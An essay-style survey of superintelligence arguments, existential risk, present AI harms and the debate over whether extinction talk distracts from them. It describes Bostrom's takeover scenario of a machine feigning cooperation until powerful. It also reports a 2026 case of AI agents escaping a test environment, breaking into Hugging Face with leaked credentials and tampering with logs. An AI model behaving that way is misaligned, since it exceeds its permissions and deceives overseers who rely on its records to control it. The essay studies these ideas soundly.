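# Superintelligence arguments and the agenda of near-term AI ethics and regulation

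## Superintelligence, present harms and the policy agenda

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. A machine that beat every chess champion and proved theorems better than any mathematician would not qualify if people were still better at running a company or persuading a jury. Nobody has built a superintelligence, but philosophers, engineers, company heads and, recently, presidents draw conclusions from the prospect of one about what to do now, including what research to fund, whether AI developers should need a licence, and whether they should slow down. A superintelligence argument is any argument of this form, whether the person making it fears superintelligence or welcomes it.

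Arguments about superintelligence are now used as premises in debates about technology already in use in factories, courts and phones. Critics say these arguments draw attention away from the harms this technology does today. Others reply that people can worry about both present harms and superintelligence, or that worrying about one leads people to worry about the other. The disagreement is partly about values and partly about the factual question of where attention, money and lawmaking would have gone without these arguments.

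### Existential risk and present harms

An existential risk, a term Bostrom introduced in 2002, is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The definition includes a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow, even if everyone survived it, but excludes a war that killed a hundred million people and left the rest to recover. Existential risk from AI and superintelligence are overlapping but distinct topics. Somebody might use a fairly ordinary AI system to design a catastrophic pathogen, and many people want superintelligence because they expect it to cure diseases.

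Superintelligence has a looser meaning outside philosophy. An AFP report in The Straits Times, *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), defines it as the theoretical point at which AI's capabilities exceed human intelligence, which is a lower bar than Bostrom's. In *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, Sinha (2026) describes President Trump urging the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which would extend the word to machines that already exist.

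Present harms are harms from AI systems already in use, such as discrimination, surveillance, unsafe robots, deepfakes and job loss. Some of these systems are robots, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* describes as physical machines that move, with sensors to perceive their surroundings and actuators, such as grippers, to act on them. AI can be software alone. Some robots use AI, but the typical industrial robot follows a fixed script with very little sensing. Public debate and many policy documents conflate robots with AI.

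Robots, automation and decision software have each been linked to harm. In 2015 a robot at a Volkswagen factory in Baunatal, Germany, gripped a contractor who was helping to install it and crushed him against a metal plate. The company blamed human error, the usual first response in a dispute over liability. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared American local labour markets between 1990 and 2007 and estimated that one more industrial robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 per cent. In 2016 reporters at ProPublica examined a commercial program's scores predicting whether defendants in Broward County, Florida, would reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had labelled about 45 per cent of the Black ones as higher risk, against about 23 per cent of the white ones. The vendor disputed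 the analysis, arguing that a given score was equally accurate for both groups.

### What an agenda is and why it is limited

An agenda is the set of problems that a field, a public or a legislature is working on at a given time. It is always much shorter than the list of problems that exist, so it matters who or what decides which problems it includes.

Newspapers and broadcasters play a large part in setting the agenda. For *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, McCombs and Shaw interviewed 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 American presidential campaign. They asked each voter what the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying, and coded the political content of the newspapers, magazines and news broadcasts that served the town. The ranking of issues by prominence in the news matched the voters' ranking almost perfectly,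 with a correlation of .967 for major news items. McCombs and Shaw were testing a hypothesis from the political scientist Bernard Cohen, who had written that the press often fails to tell people what to think but succeeds brilliantly in telling them "what to think about". They noted that the correlation does not prove the hypothesis. Editors may be responding to their readers' interests, and both groups may be responding to the Vietnam War.

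*The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (Hilgartner and Bosk, 1988) suggests why a new issue might hurt an old one. It treats public attention as a scarce resource for which problems compete in many arenas, including the press and legislatures, each with a finite "carrying capacity". A problem that breaks through in one arena tends to spread to the others. Geels and Penna (2015), quoted in *Celebrity status*, summarise the resulting hierarchy as one in which a few problems reach celebrity, a larger number are kept alive by professionals and activists, and most stay on the margins. Hilgartner and Bosk also thought that a problem needs sustained drama to hold its place, which would give human extinction an initial advantage in attracting attention over a skewed risk score used in a Florida courthouse.

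The strictest version of the idea is the zero-sum assumption: whatever one concern gains in attention or resources, another loses. Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, defended it with some homely facts. An evening newscast of the time ran for about 22 minutes and fitted in 12 to 15 stories. People whom pollsters allowed to name as many important issues as they liked came up with no more than four or five on average. Zhu then wrote the assumption down as an equation for the change in public concern about an issue from one week to the next:

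$$\Delta P_t = b\sum_i M_{t-1}\,Q_{i,t-1} \;-\; c\sum_i N_{i,t-1}\,P_{t-1}$$

$P$ is the share of the public that names the issue as the country's most important problem, and $M$ is the amount of news coverage of the issue. $Q_i$ and $N_i$ are the same two quantities for a rival issue $i$. The first sum represents recruitment, the people who shift to the issue from its rivals because of its coverage, and the second represents defection, the people who shift away because of coverage of the rivals.

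Zhu tested this on American polls and news from June 1990 to April 1991, covering the federal budget deficit, the Gulf conflict and the recession. The results for the deficit and the war fit the theory. The government shutdown of October 1990 shifted public concern from the war to the deficit, and the military build-up later shifted it back. The results for the recession did not fit, because news about the deficit or the war raised concern about it. Zhu thought this was probably because reporters kept speculating about how each would affect the economy.

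Zhu concluded that competition was still the norm because four of the six relationships in the data pointed that way. This is a generous reading, since two of those four were not statistically significant. The poll also favored finding competition, because it asked for the single most important problem and so forced issues to compete for each answer. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that issues sometimes take attention from each other and related issues sometimes pass it on. Zhu himself cites a study in which coverage of AIDS, cancer and sexually transmitted diseases was either independent or mutually reinforcing. The theory does not settle whether superintelligence relates to biased software as the war did to the deficit or as the war did to the recession.

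### Displacement

Displacement means that present harms get less attention, money or legislation than they would have if superintelligence had not been discussed. Nobody can observe what they would have got without that discussion. If they get more because of it, displacement is negative and the discussion has helped.

A falling share of coverage and a missing law are both common but poor evidence that superintelligence has drawn attention away from present harms. Suppose newspapers print 100 articles a month on present harms and none on superintelligence, and a year later they print 150 on each. The share for present harms has halved, but the coverage has grown by half. If it would otherwise have grown to 200, there was displacement, but if it would have stayed at 100, there was none. The share alone can't distinguish these cases. Laws can also be missing for many reasons other than distraction.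 One, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that people and firms with power will resist anything that restricts them, so regulation may well stay ineffective whatever philosophers are discussing.

There are five places where displacement could occur:

1. Public concern: people who hear about extinction might worry less about surveillance or their jobs.
2. Research: scholars might write about the control of future machines when they would otherwise have studied discrimination.
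3. Money: foundations, companies and governments might move grants the same way.
4. Political speech: legislators have only so many hearings and speeches in them.
5. The text of laws: a statute might regulate catastrophic risk and leave out hiring software, or a legislature might spend its one chance to pass an AI law on the wrong thing.

An issue that loses attention in one of these arenas need not lose it in the next. Zhu described the public agenda as a series of filters whose capacity shrinks from interest groups through the media and the audience to policymakers, and a filter can stop a fashionable issue as well as an unfashionable one. For example, newspapers could give heavy coverage to the risk of extinction while a parliament passed a law on deepfakes with little publicity.

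### AI ethics and AI safety

The two research communities behind this dispute are AI ethics, which centres on present harms and justice, and AI safety, which centres on controlling increasingly capable systems. These names have stuck, although they distinguish the two poorly. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) point out in *Views on AI aren't binary* that concern for people in the distant future is itself an ethical position, and that discrimination by police software is a safety issue for the person it affects.

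AI ethics came out of work on algorithmic bias and fairness, critical theory, and the social study of science. AI safety has older roots in control theory, but many of its present members came to it through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good, and longtermism, the view that the interests of future generations should weigh heavily in present decisions. Bristow and colleagues trace much of the disagreement between the two groups to one question of probability. People in AI safety tend to think that, if development continues, somebody will eventually build autonomous agents that nobody can control, while people in AI ethics tend to think the chance of this is negligible for the foreseeable future. To someone who holds the second view, a grant for research on controlling superintelligence looks like a waste of money that could have gone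 to people whom AI systems are hurting today. The two sides also disagree about whether the money would have gone to those people.

Researchers concerned about superintelligence and those focused on AI's present harms agree on more than their public exchanges suggest. Both groups think that technology companies usually fail to take responsibility seriously, and they want robust regulation and support many of the same proposals. Many researchers fit neither group's stereotype.

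### The quarrel from 1965 to 2026

The idea of superintelligence is far older than the dispute over it. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far outdo any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he reasoned, it could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. People would never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Policymakers paid little attention to that condition for half a century.

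Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) changed that. It devoted several hundred pages to the proviso, arguing that a machine with almost any goal might find reasons to resist its makers, and it was read in the technology industry and in government. A reply came in October 2016, when Kate Crawford, a scholar of technology and society, and the law professor Ryan Calo published *There is a blind spot in AI research* in the journal *Nature*. They argued that fears about AI's future impact were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already deployed, and that there was no agreed method for assessing how those systems affected the people subject to them. Their examples included the reoffending scores. The article is an early and prominent statement of the distraction argument, which holds that talk of existential risk from AI displaces attention to present harms. Crawford and Calo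 made the argument about researchers, and later critics have extended it to the press, donors and legislators.

In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released its model GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter calling on all laboratories to pause training more powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. According to Bristow and colleagues, other researchers working on AI's risks to society responded that the letter put speculative dangers ahead of harms the industry was already causing. In May, more than 350 people, by Rolling Stone India's count, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the heads of two companies building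 the technology. Critics then also suspected that the warnings were good for business.

The dispute flared up again on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher still at Anthropic, publicly backed him and put the risk that AI kills everyone in the next decade at more than 10 per cent, though The Straits Times reports that he also called the risk from current models low. Within days Amodei published an essay asking for cooperation between laboratories and countries to pace development, according to *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026). Franzen instead feared that people would use AI to oppress and kill other people.

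Opinion did not divide along the usual political lines. On 14 September, two left-wing American magazines took opposite sides. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) argued that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) called for fear and aggressive regulation. Two weeks later, Sinha complained that safety concerns had "completely hijacked" the conversation, which Sinha said had happened at least once a year since the pause letter. On 1 October, Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist and one of the industry's best-known critics, said in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) that company leaders advertise faulty systems as superintelligent while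 lobbying to regulate themselves. She called this "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry steers the rules that should constrain it.

### How speculative the worry is in late 2026

Concerns about superintelligence were easier to call "speculative" in 2016 than they are now. OpenAI has announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating got out of their test environment, used leaked credentials to enter the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tampered with the logs. OpenAI stopped training its latest models for two weeks in August and resumed under tighter controls. The Straits Times reports that industry leaders say AI systems will soon be able to design and train their own successors with little human help, the step that Good's argument depends on.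 Sinha objects that talk of breakouts and rogue agents credits software with a mind, but does not deny that the break-in took place.

Superintelligence in Bostrom's sense and extinction both remain forecasts. Hubinger's 10 per cent is a personal judgement with no record of past cases behind it. The Hugging Face break-in, by contrast, was a present harm, because it came from an existing system. It was also the kind of event that people in AI safety had warned about for years.

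## How superintelligence arguments serve as premises for policy

People in AI safety warned about break-ins like the one at Hugging Face largely because of an argument that Bostrom assembled between 2012 and 2014, using ideas from Good, Alan Turing and others. The argument is a four-step forecast, so anyone who uses it to justify a law or a budget has to add a premise about what matters or about what other people will do. These added premises can support opposite policies.

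### The core argument

The argument starts with Good's intelligence explosion. In his 2014 book Bostrom expressed the speed of the process as a fraction, which Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, sets out in order to attack it:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimization power is the skilled effort going into improving a machine's intelligence, and recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise that intelligence by one unit. If the machine does most of this work itself, the effort grows in proportion to its intelligence, $I$. Intelligence then grows exponentially if recalcitrance stays constant. If recalcitrance instead falls as $1/I$, intelligence grows at a rate proportional to $I^2$ and approaches infinity at a finite date. With Bostrom's illustrative numbers, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater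 within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. No real machine would reach infinity, but people would have very little warning of such growth. Bostrom thought the real process would most likely take between minutes and a few years.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. If so, a more intelligent machine would not necessarily be kinder. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" for skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. A machine could have a great deal of this skill and use all of it to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple mind could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also discusses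 the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays and would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain on Wednesday. Parfit argued that this is irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, because the man could still be excellent at planning and so count as intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people defend the orthogonality thesis as a claim about possibility but then use it as if hostile goals were likely. The criticism is fair, although Bostrom also makes a claim about likelihood when he argues that a machine with a simple goal, such as calculating digits of pi, would be easier to build than one with humanlike values. That seemed natural when people pictured programmers writing the goal in by hand, but it is much less obvious for models trained on enormous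 amounts of human writing.

The next step is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones. A machine that calculates digits of pi will calculate more of them if it stays on, keeps its goal, and has more computers. It therefore has reason to protect itself and its goal and to acquire resources, even if it hates no one. Giving the machine a modest goal may not prevent this. Bostrom imagines a machine whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using more resources to check that there were 32 and that each met the specification, as long as it had no better use for them. He adds that the analysis is more complicated if the machine has rivals of similar power.

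The last step is loss of control. Bostrom argues that an intelligence explosion that takes months or less would probably put a single project far enough ahead to dominate the world. The project's superintelligence could then pursue its goal regardless of what people wanted. If that goal were to calculate digits of pi, the machine might cooperate while it was weak because cooperation produced more digits, then stop once it expected to calculate more by destroying the human species. A machine's good behaviour while it is weak is therefore poor evidence of how it will behave once it is powerful.

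### Four premises that turn the forecast into a policy

If all four steps are right, a government could respond by banning the largest AI systems, by paying for research on controlling them, or by trying to build a superintelligence before a hostile country does. Even people who agree that the only aim is survival can disagree about the means. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, lists four ways humanity might survive: science stalls, people ban further development, powerful AI systems turn out to have goals that lead them to leave people alone, or people reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. People who expect science to stall need to do very little, those who rely on a ban should use AI accidents to build support for it, and those who rely on detection should fund monitoring.

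The premises that people add to the forecast are mostly of four kinds:

1. Priority by expected value: multiply the size of each possible loss by its probability, and put the problems where action reduces that product most at the top of the agenda.
2. Precaution: where a mistake would be irreversible, hold back until somebody has shown that going ahead is safe, even if nobody can put a number on the danger.
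3. The race: somebody is going to build superintelligence and whoever gets there first wins, so it had better be us.
4. The promise: superintelligence will cure diseases and end poverty, which will repay the present costs of building it, so delay is itself a harm.

Arguments from expected value and precaution usually support restraint, such as licences, compulsory tests, a pause or a ban. Arguments about the race to build superintelligence and its promised benefits support haste, and therefore lighter rules, faster construction and more tolerance for damage during development.

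Both arguments for haste are hard to reconcile with the core argument. They share its first premise, that superintelligence would be enormously powerful, because only such a machine could give its owner world dominance or abolish ageing. But if people lose control of the first superintelligence, the country that built it hasn't won anything, and the cures may never arrive. Anyone who argues for haste has to deny that people would lose control, believe that the loss can be avoided, or accept the risk.

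### Expected value and precaution

According to the usual expected-value reasoning, which Greaves gives in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the possible catastrophes are so large that even a tiny reduction in their probability could plausibly matter a great deal. For example, a 1 per cent chance that AI kills all 8 billion people alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths, more than die of all causes in a year.

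But a policy only changes the probability of extinction, so it would not save all of those 80 million. One that removed a ten-thousandth of the risk, taking it from 1 per cent to 0.9999 per cent, would save 8,000 lives in expectation. If the same money spent on safer medical software would certainly save 10,000, the present harm comes first. If the policy removed a thousandth of the risk, it would save 80,000 in expectation, and extinction would come first. The ranking therefore depends on how much the policy reduces the risk, and nobody knows, even to within a factor of ten, how much a licensing law would change the probability of extinction, or whether it would raise it.

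The expected benefit is much larger if future generations count. Bostrom (2013) writes in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* that, on many theories of value, even relatively small reductions in existential risk have enormous expected value. He estimated that cutting the risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least as much as saving 100 million lives, which implies around $10^{16}$ future people. On that count, the policy that saved 8,000 people is worth 10 billion lives, more than any programme for medical software could save.

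Thorstad replies that the case for reducing existential risk is stronger when the risk is lower, according to Harris's *Summary* of his paper *High risk, low reward*. Suppose every century carries the same probability $r$ of extinction, and successive centuries are worth $v$, $2v$, $3v$ and so on, as life improves. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction $f$ is then worth $fv/r$. If $r$ is 20 per cent, abolishing this century's risk altogether is worth only five times $v$, which is important but not astronomical, because humanity would face the same risk in every later century. A believer in superintelligence can answer that $r$ will fall because a safe superintelligence would protect people from most other dangers, but the astronomical value then depends on this further forecast.

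Precautionary arguments call for restricting AI without calculating expected harm. The writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want countries to enforce a global ban on advanced AI, on the computing infrastructure behind it and on research into better algorithms. They think humanity will almost certainly be destroyed otherwise, but others say that even a one-in-ten chance of annihilation would justify an indefinite moratorium. These arguments assume that holding back is safe. Their advocates also need a reason to take an AI catastrophe more seriously than the catastrophes people can imagine for nearly any other technology.

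### The race and the promise

*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a 2026 summary of the philosopher's views, explains why an intelligence explosion would make second place worth very little. While progress is steady, a laboratory that starts a year behind stays roughly a year behind. If AI systems begin to improve themselves and progress accelerates sharply, the first laboratory to reach that point could effectively be many years ahead, and fear of this makes all of them hurry. Cappelen and colleagues think the same pressure makes a ban difficult, because every country would have to agree to it while wanting the benefits for itself. Ord is more hopeful and thinks the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence, since the danger will be easier to see once existing systems display it.

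Belief in a race to superintelligence can cause harm even if nobody ever builds one. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have no idea how to create a superintelligence, but that people who think humanity's fate rests on winning care less about the damage they do along the way. He blames this attitude for the Hugging Face break-in, though he allows that OpenAI may also have wanted a good test score before selling shares to the public. His complaint differs from the objection that superintelligence arguments distract from present harms, because he claims that such an argument helped cause one.

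For the promise, the most careful case comes from Bostrom himself. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal. The condition is mortality: about 170,000 people die every day. Suppose that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would keep everyone's annual risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it at once, with a probability $x$ of killing everybody, raises life expectancy if

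$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40,$$

which holds for any $x$ below about 97 per cent.

The figure is so high mainly because of the assumed 1,400 years of life. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the threshold would be 33 per cent. The 97 per cent threshold also implies that a 97 per cent chance of immediate death and a 3 per cent chance of 1,400 years is slightly better than a certain 40 years, and few people would accept that gamble. Bostrom also considers more complicated models, in which safety research reduces the danger over time and people care less about distant years. In most of them, the best delay is at most a few years. In many cases the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

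In 2014 Bostrom wanted to delay human-level AI until somebody had worked out how to control it. In his 2026 paper *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, he still thinks that superintelligence could kill everyone, but he counts only the interests of people already alive. This change in the added premise is enough to turn a case for a long delay into a case for a short one. He points out that very long delays can be best if possible future people count too. When a critic predicted in an online discussion that people would quote the paper as vague support for acceleration, Bostrom replied that he was examining one element of ethics at a time and would not, all things considered, endorse a view that counts only existing people. The mathematician Olle Häggström was not reassured, and in *Full speed ahead* he calls the paper's acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

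### Two meanings of "intelligence"

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021) that the core argument fails even before anyone adds a premise to it. They reduce it to two claims: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goals (orthogonality). They accept both claims but think "intelligence" means something different in each. In their view, a machine would escape human control because it had general intelligence, which is the human kind to a greater degree and includes the ability to step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. Orthogonality is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal.

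They use an army as an illustration. A foot soldier finds good ways to carry out orders, while a general keeps redefining the problem and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. A machine with the soldier's kind of intelligence would never consider anything beyond the game of Go, whereas one with the general's kind could realise that it cannot win if somebody turns it off. They ask why the second machine would not also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go.

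Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, argues that a machine could consider changing its goal and reject the idea. For example, a machine that maximises paperclips might consider preserving ecosystems instead. It would judge both goals by the number of paperclips they would produce, so changing goals would nearly always seem a mistake. It could recognise that killing everyone breaks the Ten Commandments and do it anyway, because its goal doesn't involve obeying them. Häggström does find exceptions. A stronger machine might threaten to destroy every paperclip in sight unless the first machine adopted the goal of preserving ecosystems, and offer it $10^{17}$ paperclips for agreeing. The first machine would then change its goal because doing so would result in more paperclips.

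He also offers Müller and Cannon a possible defense, which he calls the Moral Realism Tall Order. It requires that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that knowing them makes the agent act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims, and even if they were true, they would not guarantee safety. If pleasure were the only objective good, a perfectly moral superintelligence might turn human bodies into some material that felt more pleasure per kilogram.

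I think Häggström has the stronger argument in this exchange, since even people can understand a moral rule without caring about it.

The reply assumes a machine with a single, stable final goal, and Häggström concedes that his defence of that assumption is a little circular. Whether training produces such a goal is an empirical question. The dispute matters less for policy than it might seem, because Müller and Cannon still expect that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly. They conclude that existential risk from AI is worth investigating in case they are wrong.

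### Whether growth can keep accelerating

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that an intelligence explosion would follow. Rapid growth often stops. A 1960 model, for example, predicted that the world's population would become infinite by 2026, but growth slowed instead. Thorstad therefore asks for very strong evidence for the claim that machines will become several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and he gives four more reasons to doubt it.

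Good ideas get harder to find. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Bottlenecks also limit progress. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process can get at most ten times faster. Chips run into physical limits such as heat and the size of atoms. More computing power also doesn't bring a proportional gain in intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear gains in performance.

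The evidence about performance is weaker than it looks because it depends on the scale used to measure performance. In chess, every 400 Elo points multiplies the stronger player's odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in Elo is an exponential rise in those odds. General intelligence has no agreed scale, so it is hard to say which kind of growth would count as an explosion.

The point about ideas is harder to answer. Suppose that research effort grows as $I^a$ and recalcitrance as $I^b$, so that

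$$\frac{dI}{dt} = kI^{\,a-b}.$$

Growth is faster than exponential only if $a-b$ is greater than 1. Bostrom's illustration has $a=1$ and $b=-1$, so improvements get easier as the machine gets smarter. He supported this with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, assuming that the effort behind it had stayed roughly constant. But Thorstad points out that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and that the industry kept up the pace by spending far more on labour and capital. This suggests that $b$ is positive, in which case growth with $a=1$ would be slower than exponential. But the same history shows that enough extra effort can make up for harder problems. If companies could copy AI researchers by the million, the copies might supply that effort, and $a$ could then be well above 1.

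If Thorstad is right, the arguments for restraint and for haste both become somewhat less urgent. Slower growth gives rivals time to catch up and everyone else time to react, so a laboratory in second place has less reason to rush. He adds that safety research on today's systems might be useless for later ones, and that later generations may be richer and better informed. Some danger would remain, however. Cappelen and colleagues describe a scenario in which millions of AI systems with only human-level intelligence run much of the economy and many weapons, and come into conflict with people. Thorstad thinks such arguments have yet to show how these systems could destroy humanity, given that even the deliberate use of every nuclear weapon would probably not do so.

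### Possible but not worth worrying about

Other philosophers accept that a hostile superintelligence is possible but deny that this should influence anyone's plans. Floridi (2016), in *Should we be afraid of AI?*, compares the future of AI to a dark room. People can panic about monsters in it, or they can turn on the light and avoid bumping into the furniture. His example of the furniture is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began repeating Nazi abuse from Twitter users and lasted 16 hours. He considers "true AI", meaning the kind in films, utterly implausible.

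In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, Agar (2016) separates two claims that he thinks Bostrom conflates. The first is that people could do little to stop a superintelligence that formed the goal of exterminating them. The second is that AI research is likely to produce such a superintelligence. He argues that Bostrom's thought experiments support only the first claim, but only the second would justify delaying AI research.

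Agar also distinguishes unsolved problems that people can reasonably expect to solve, such as making a car battery last 600 kilometres, from those they cannot, such as fetching a live Tyrannosaurus from the Cretaceous. He places the control of AI in the first group. He argues that machines will acquire the ability to act in the world gradually, so the early ones will be clumsy and their makers will notice and correct bad behaviour, as parents do. Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, could name Christchurch as New Zealand's second-largest city but could not plan a trip there. Because he expects the solution to come from building AI, Agar thinks delaying the research would delay both the solution and benefits such as better cancer treatment. He likens the remaining risk to the small chance of a heart attack on a morning jog.

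Bostrom worried most that a machine with the wrong goal might behave well for as long as its makers could correct it. The analogy with batteries leaves this out, since a battery has no goal that would lead it to perform well in tests and badly on the road. Agar's plan works if bad goals become apparent early. The jogging analogy also omits a difference in who bears the risk, because a jogger risks only his own safety, while a company building superintelligence puts everyone at risk.

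### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Machines have become much more capable since Floridi and Agar wrote. AI has solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, and AI agents can now carry out long plans that were far beyond Watson. This strengthens the premise that machines can surpass the best people at very demanding intellectual work. It also makes the promise more credible, at least as a claim about faster research, but it isn't evidence that anyone will live for 1,400 years. Newport still thinks superintelligence is many key innovations away, but it is now harder to be confident about that.

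The Hugging Face break-in gives some support to instrumental convergence, because the agents gained unauthorized access and tampered with the logs while working on a test. Newport attributes the episode to recklessness, because OpenAI had removed restrictions and contained the agents poorly. The two explanations are compatible, because instrumental convergence is a claim about what capable agents will do when they are poorly contained. The episode doesn't show that the agents had a lasting goal of their own. OpenAI was able to stop training and tighten its controls, which is the kind of second chance that Agar expected, but the tampering is a reason not to rely on clumsy machines misbehaving openly.

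The intelligence explosion would remain an open question even if AI systems came to design their own successors, because the question about $a$ and $b$ would still be unanswered. A solution to a famous problem shows how capable a machine is, but not whether each improvement makes the next one easier. Orthogonality is a claim about possibility, so recent events hardly bear on it, and the goals that training will give much stronger machines are still unknown. The evidence that companies believe in a race is stronger than the evidence that the winner would take everything. The arguments from expected value and precaution depend partly on value judgments, which no experiment can settle, and the most important fact for calculating expected value, how far a given policy lowers the risk, is still unknown.

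### Policy under uncertainty

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, as a tool that may transform society but that people can and should keep under control. They distinguish the invention of new AI methods from the development of products and from their adoption, and expect the largest economic and social effects to take decades because each stage can move only so fast. They consider the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent. They describe a future in which AI is far more advanced than it was in 2025 and controlling it makes up a growing part of people's work.

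A proof of a famous theorem gives some reason to doubt their rejection of a sudden takeoff, but it doesn't refute their forecast about adoption, because it is evidence about methods. The break-in gives some reason to doubt their confidence about control. They admit they may be wrong, and present the essay as a worldview rather than a point-by-point defence.

Their advice on policy matters even to people who doubt the forecast. Drastic measures to contain a superintelligence, they argue, would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal, because the harms would then resemble those of earlier technologies in capitalist societies, such as inequality. Let $p$ be the probability that an uncontrollable superintelligence is close, $L$ the loss that a drastic restriction would prevent in that case, and $C$ the harm that the restriction would do otherwise. The restriction is worthwhile in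 expectation if

$$pL > (1-p)C.$$

If $L$ is set to human extinction, a very small $p$ is enough to justify the restriction. But $L$ should include only the loss that the restriction would prevent, which may be small if companies evade it or move abroad, and $C$ falls on people who are certain to exist.

Narayanan and Kapoor decline to put numbers on their forecast. They recommend policies that reduce uncertainty, and they propose resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from damage, as the main approach to catastrophic risks. Reporting rules for AI accidents, for example, would be useful whether the next accident came from a biased hiring program or an agent that had escaped its test. Resilience helps less against a catastrophe from which nobody recovers. Learning more before imposing drastic restrictions makes sense only if there will still be time to impose them, and how much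 time there is depends on the growth rate that Bostrom and Thorstad disagree about.

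## The argument that superintelligence distracts from present harms

According to the distraction argument, talk of superintelligence does harm even when no government acts on it, because it takes attention away from present harms. Crawford and Calo made this argument about researchers' attention in 2016. It became common in the press in the summer of 2023, after the pause letter and the one-sentence statement on extinction, and returned in September 2026 after Coxon's resignation. Its proponents agree that present harms are getting too little attention, but disagree about whether anyone intends this.

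### What the critics say

In a June 2023 editorial, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", *Nature*'s editors argued that picturing AI as an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race for it, which brings technology firms investment and weakens the case for regulating them. They said it also lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of AI's risks. They compared such talk to "a magician's sleight of hand", a phrase quoted in *Big bang, low bar* (Price 2024), a reply to the editorial.

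Gebru made a similar complaint that month at RightsCon, a conference on technology and human rights. She questioned the credibility of people who invest heavily in AI, praise its potential and then warn that it could end humanity. In October 2026 she told Democracy Now! that company leaders want to regulate themselves so that nobody can hold them liable under existing laws.

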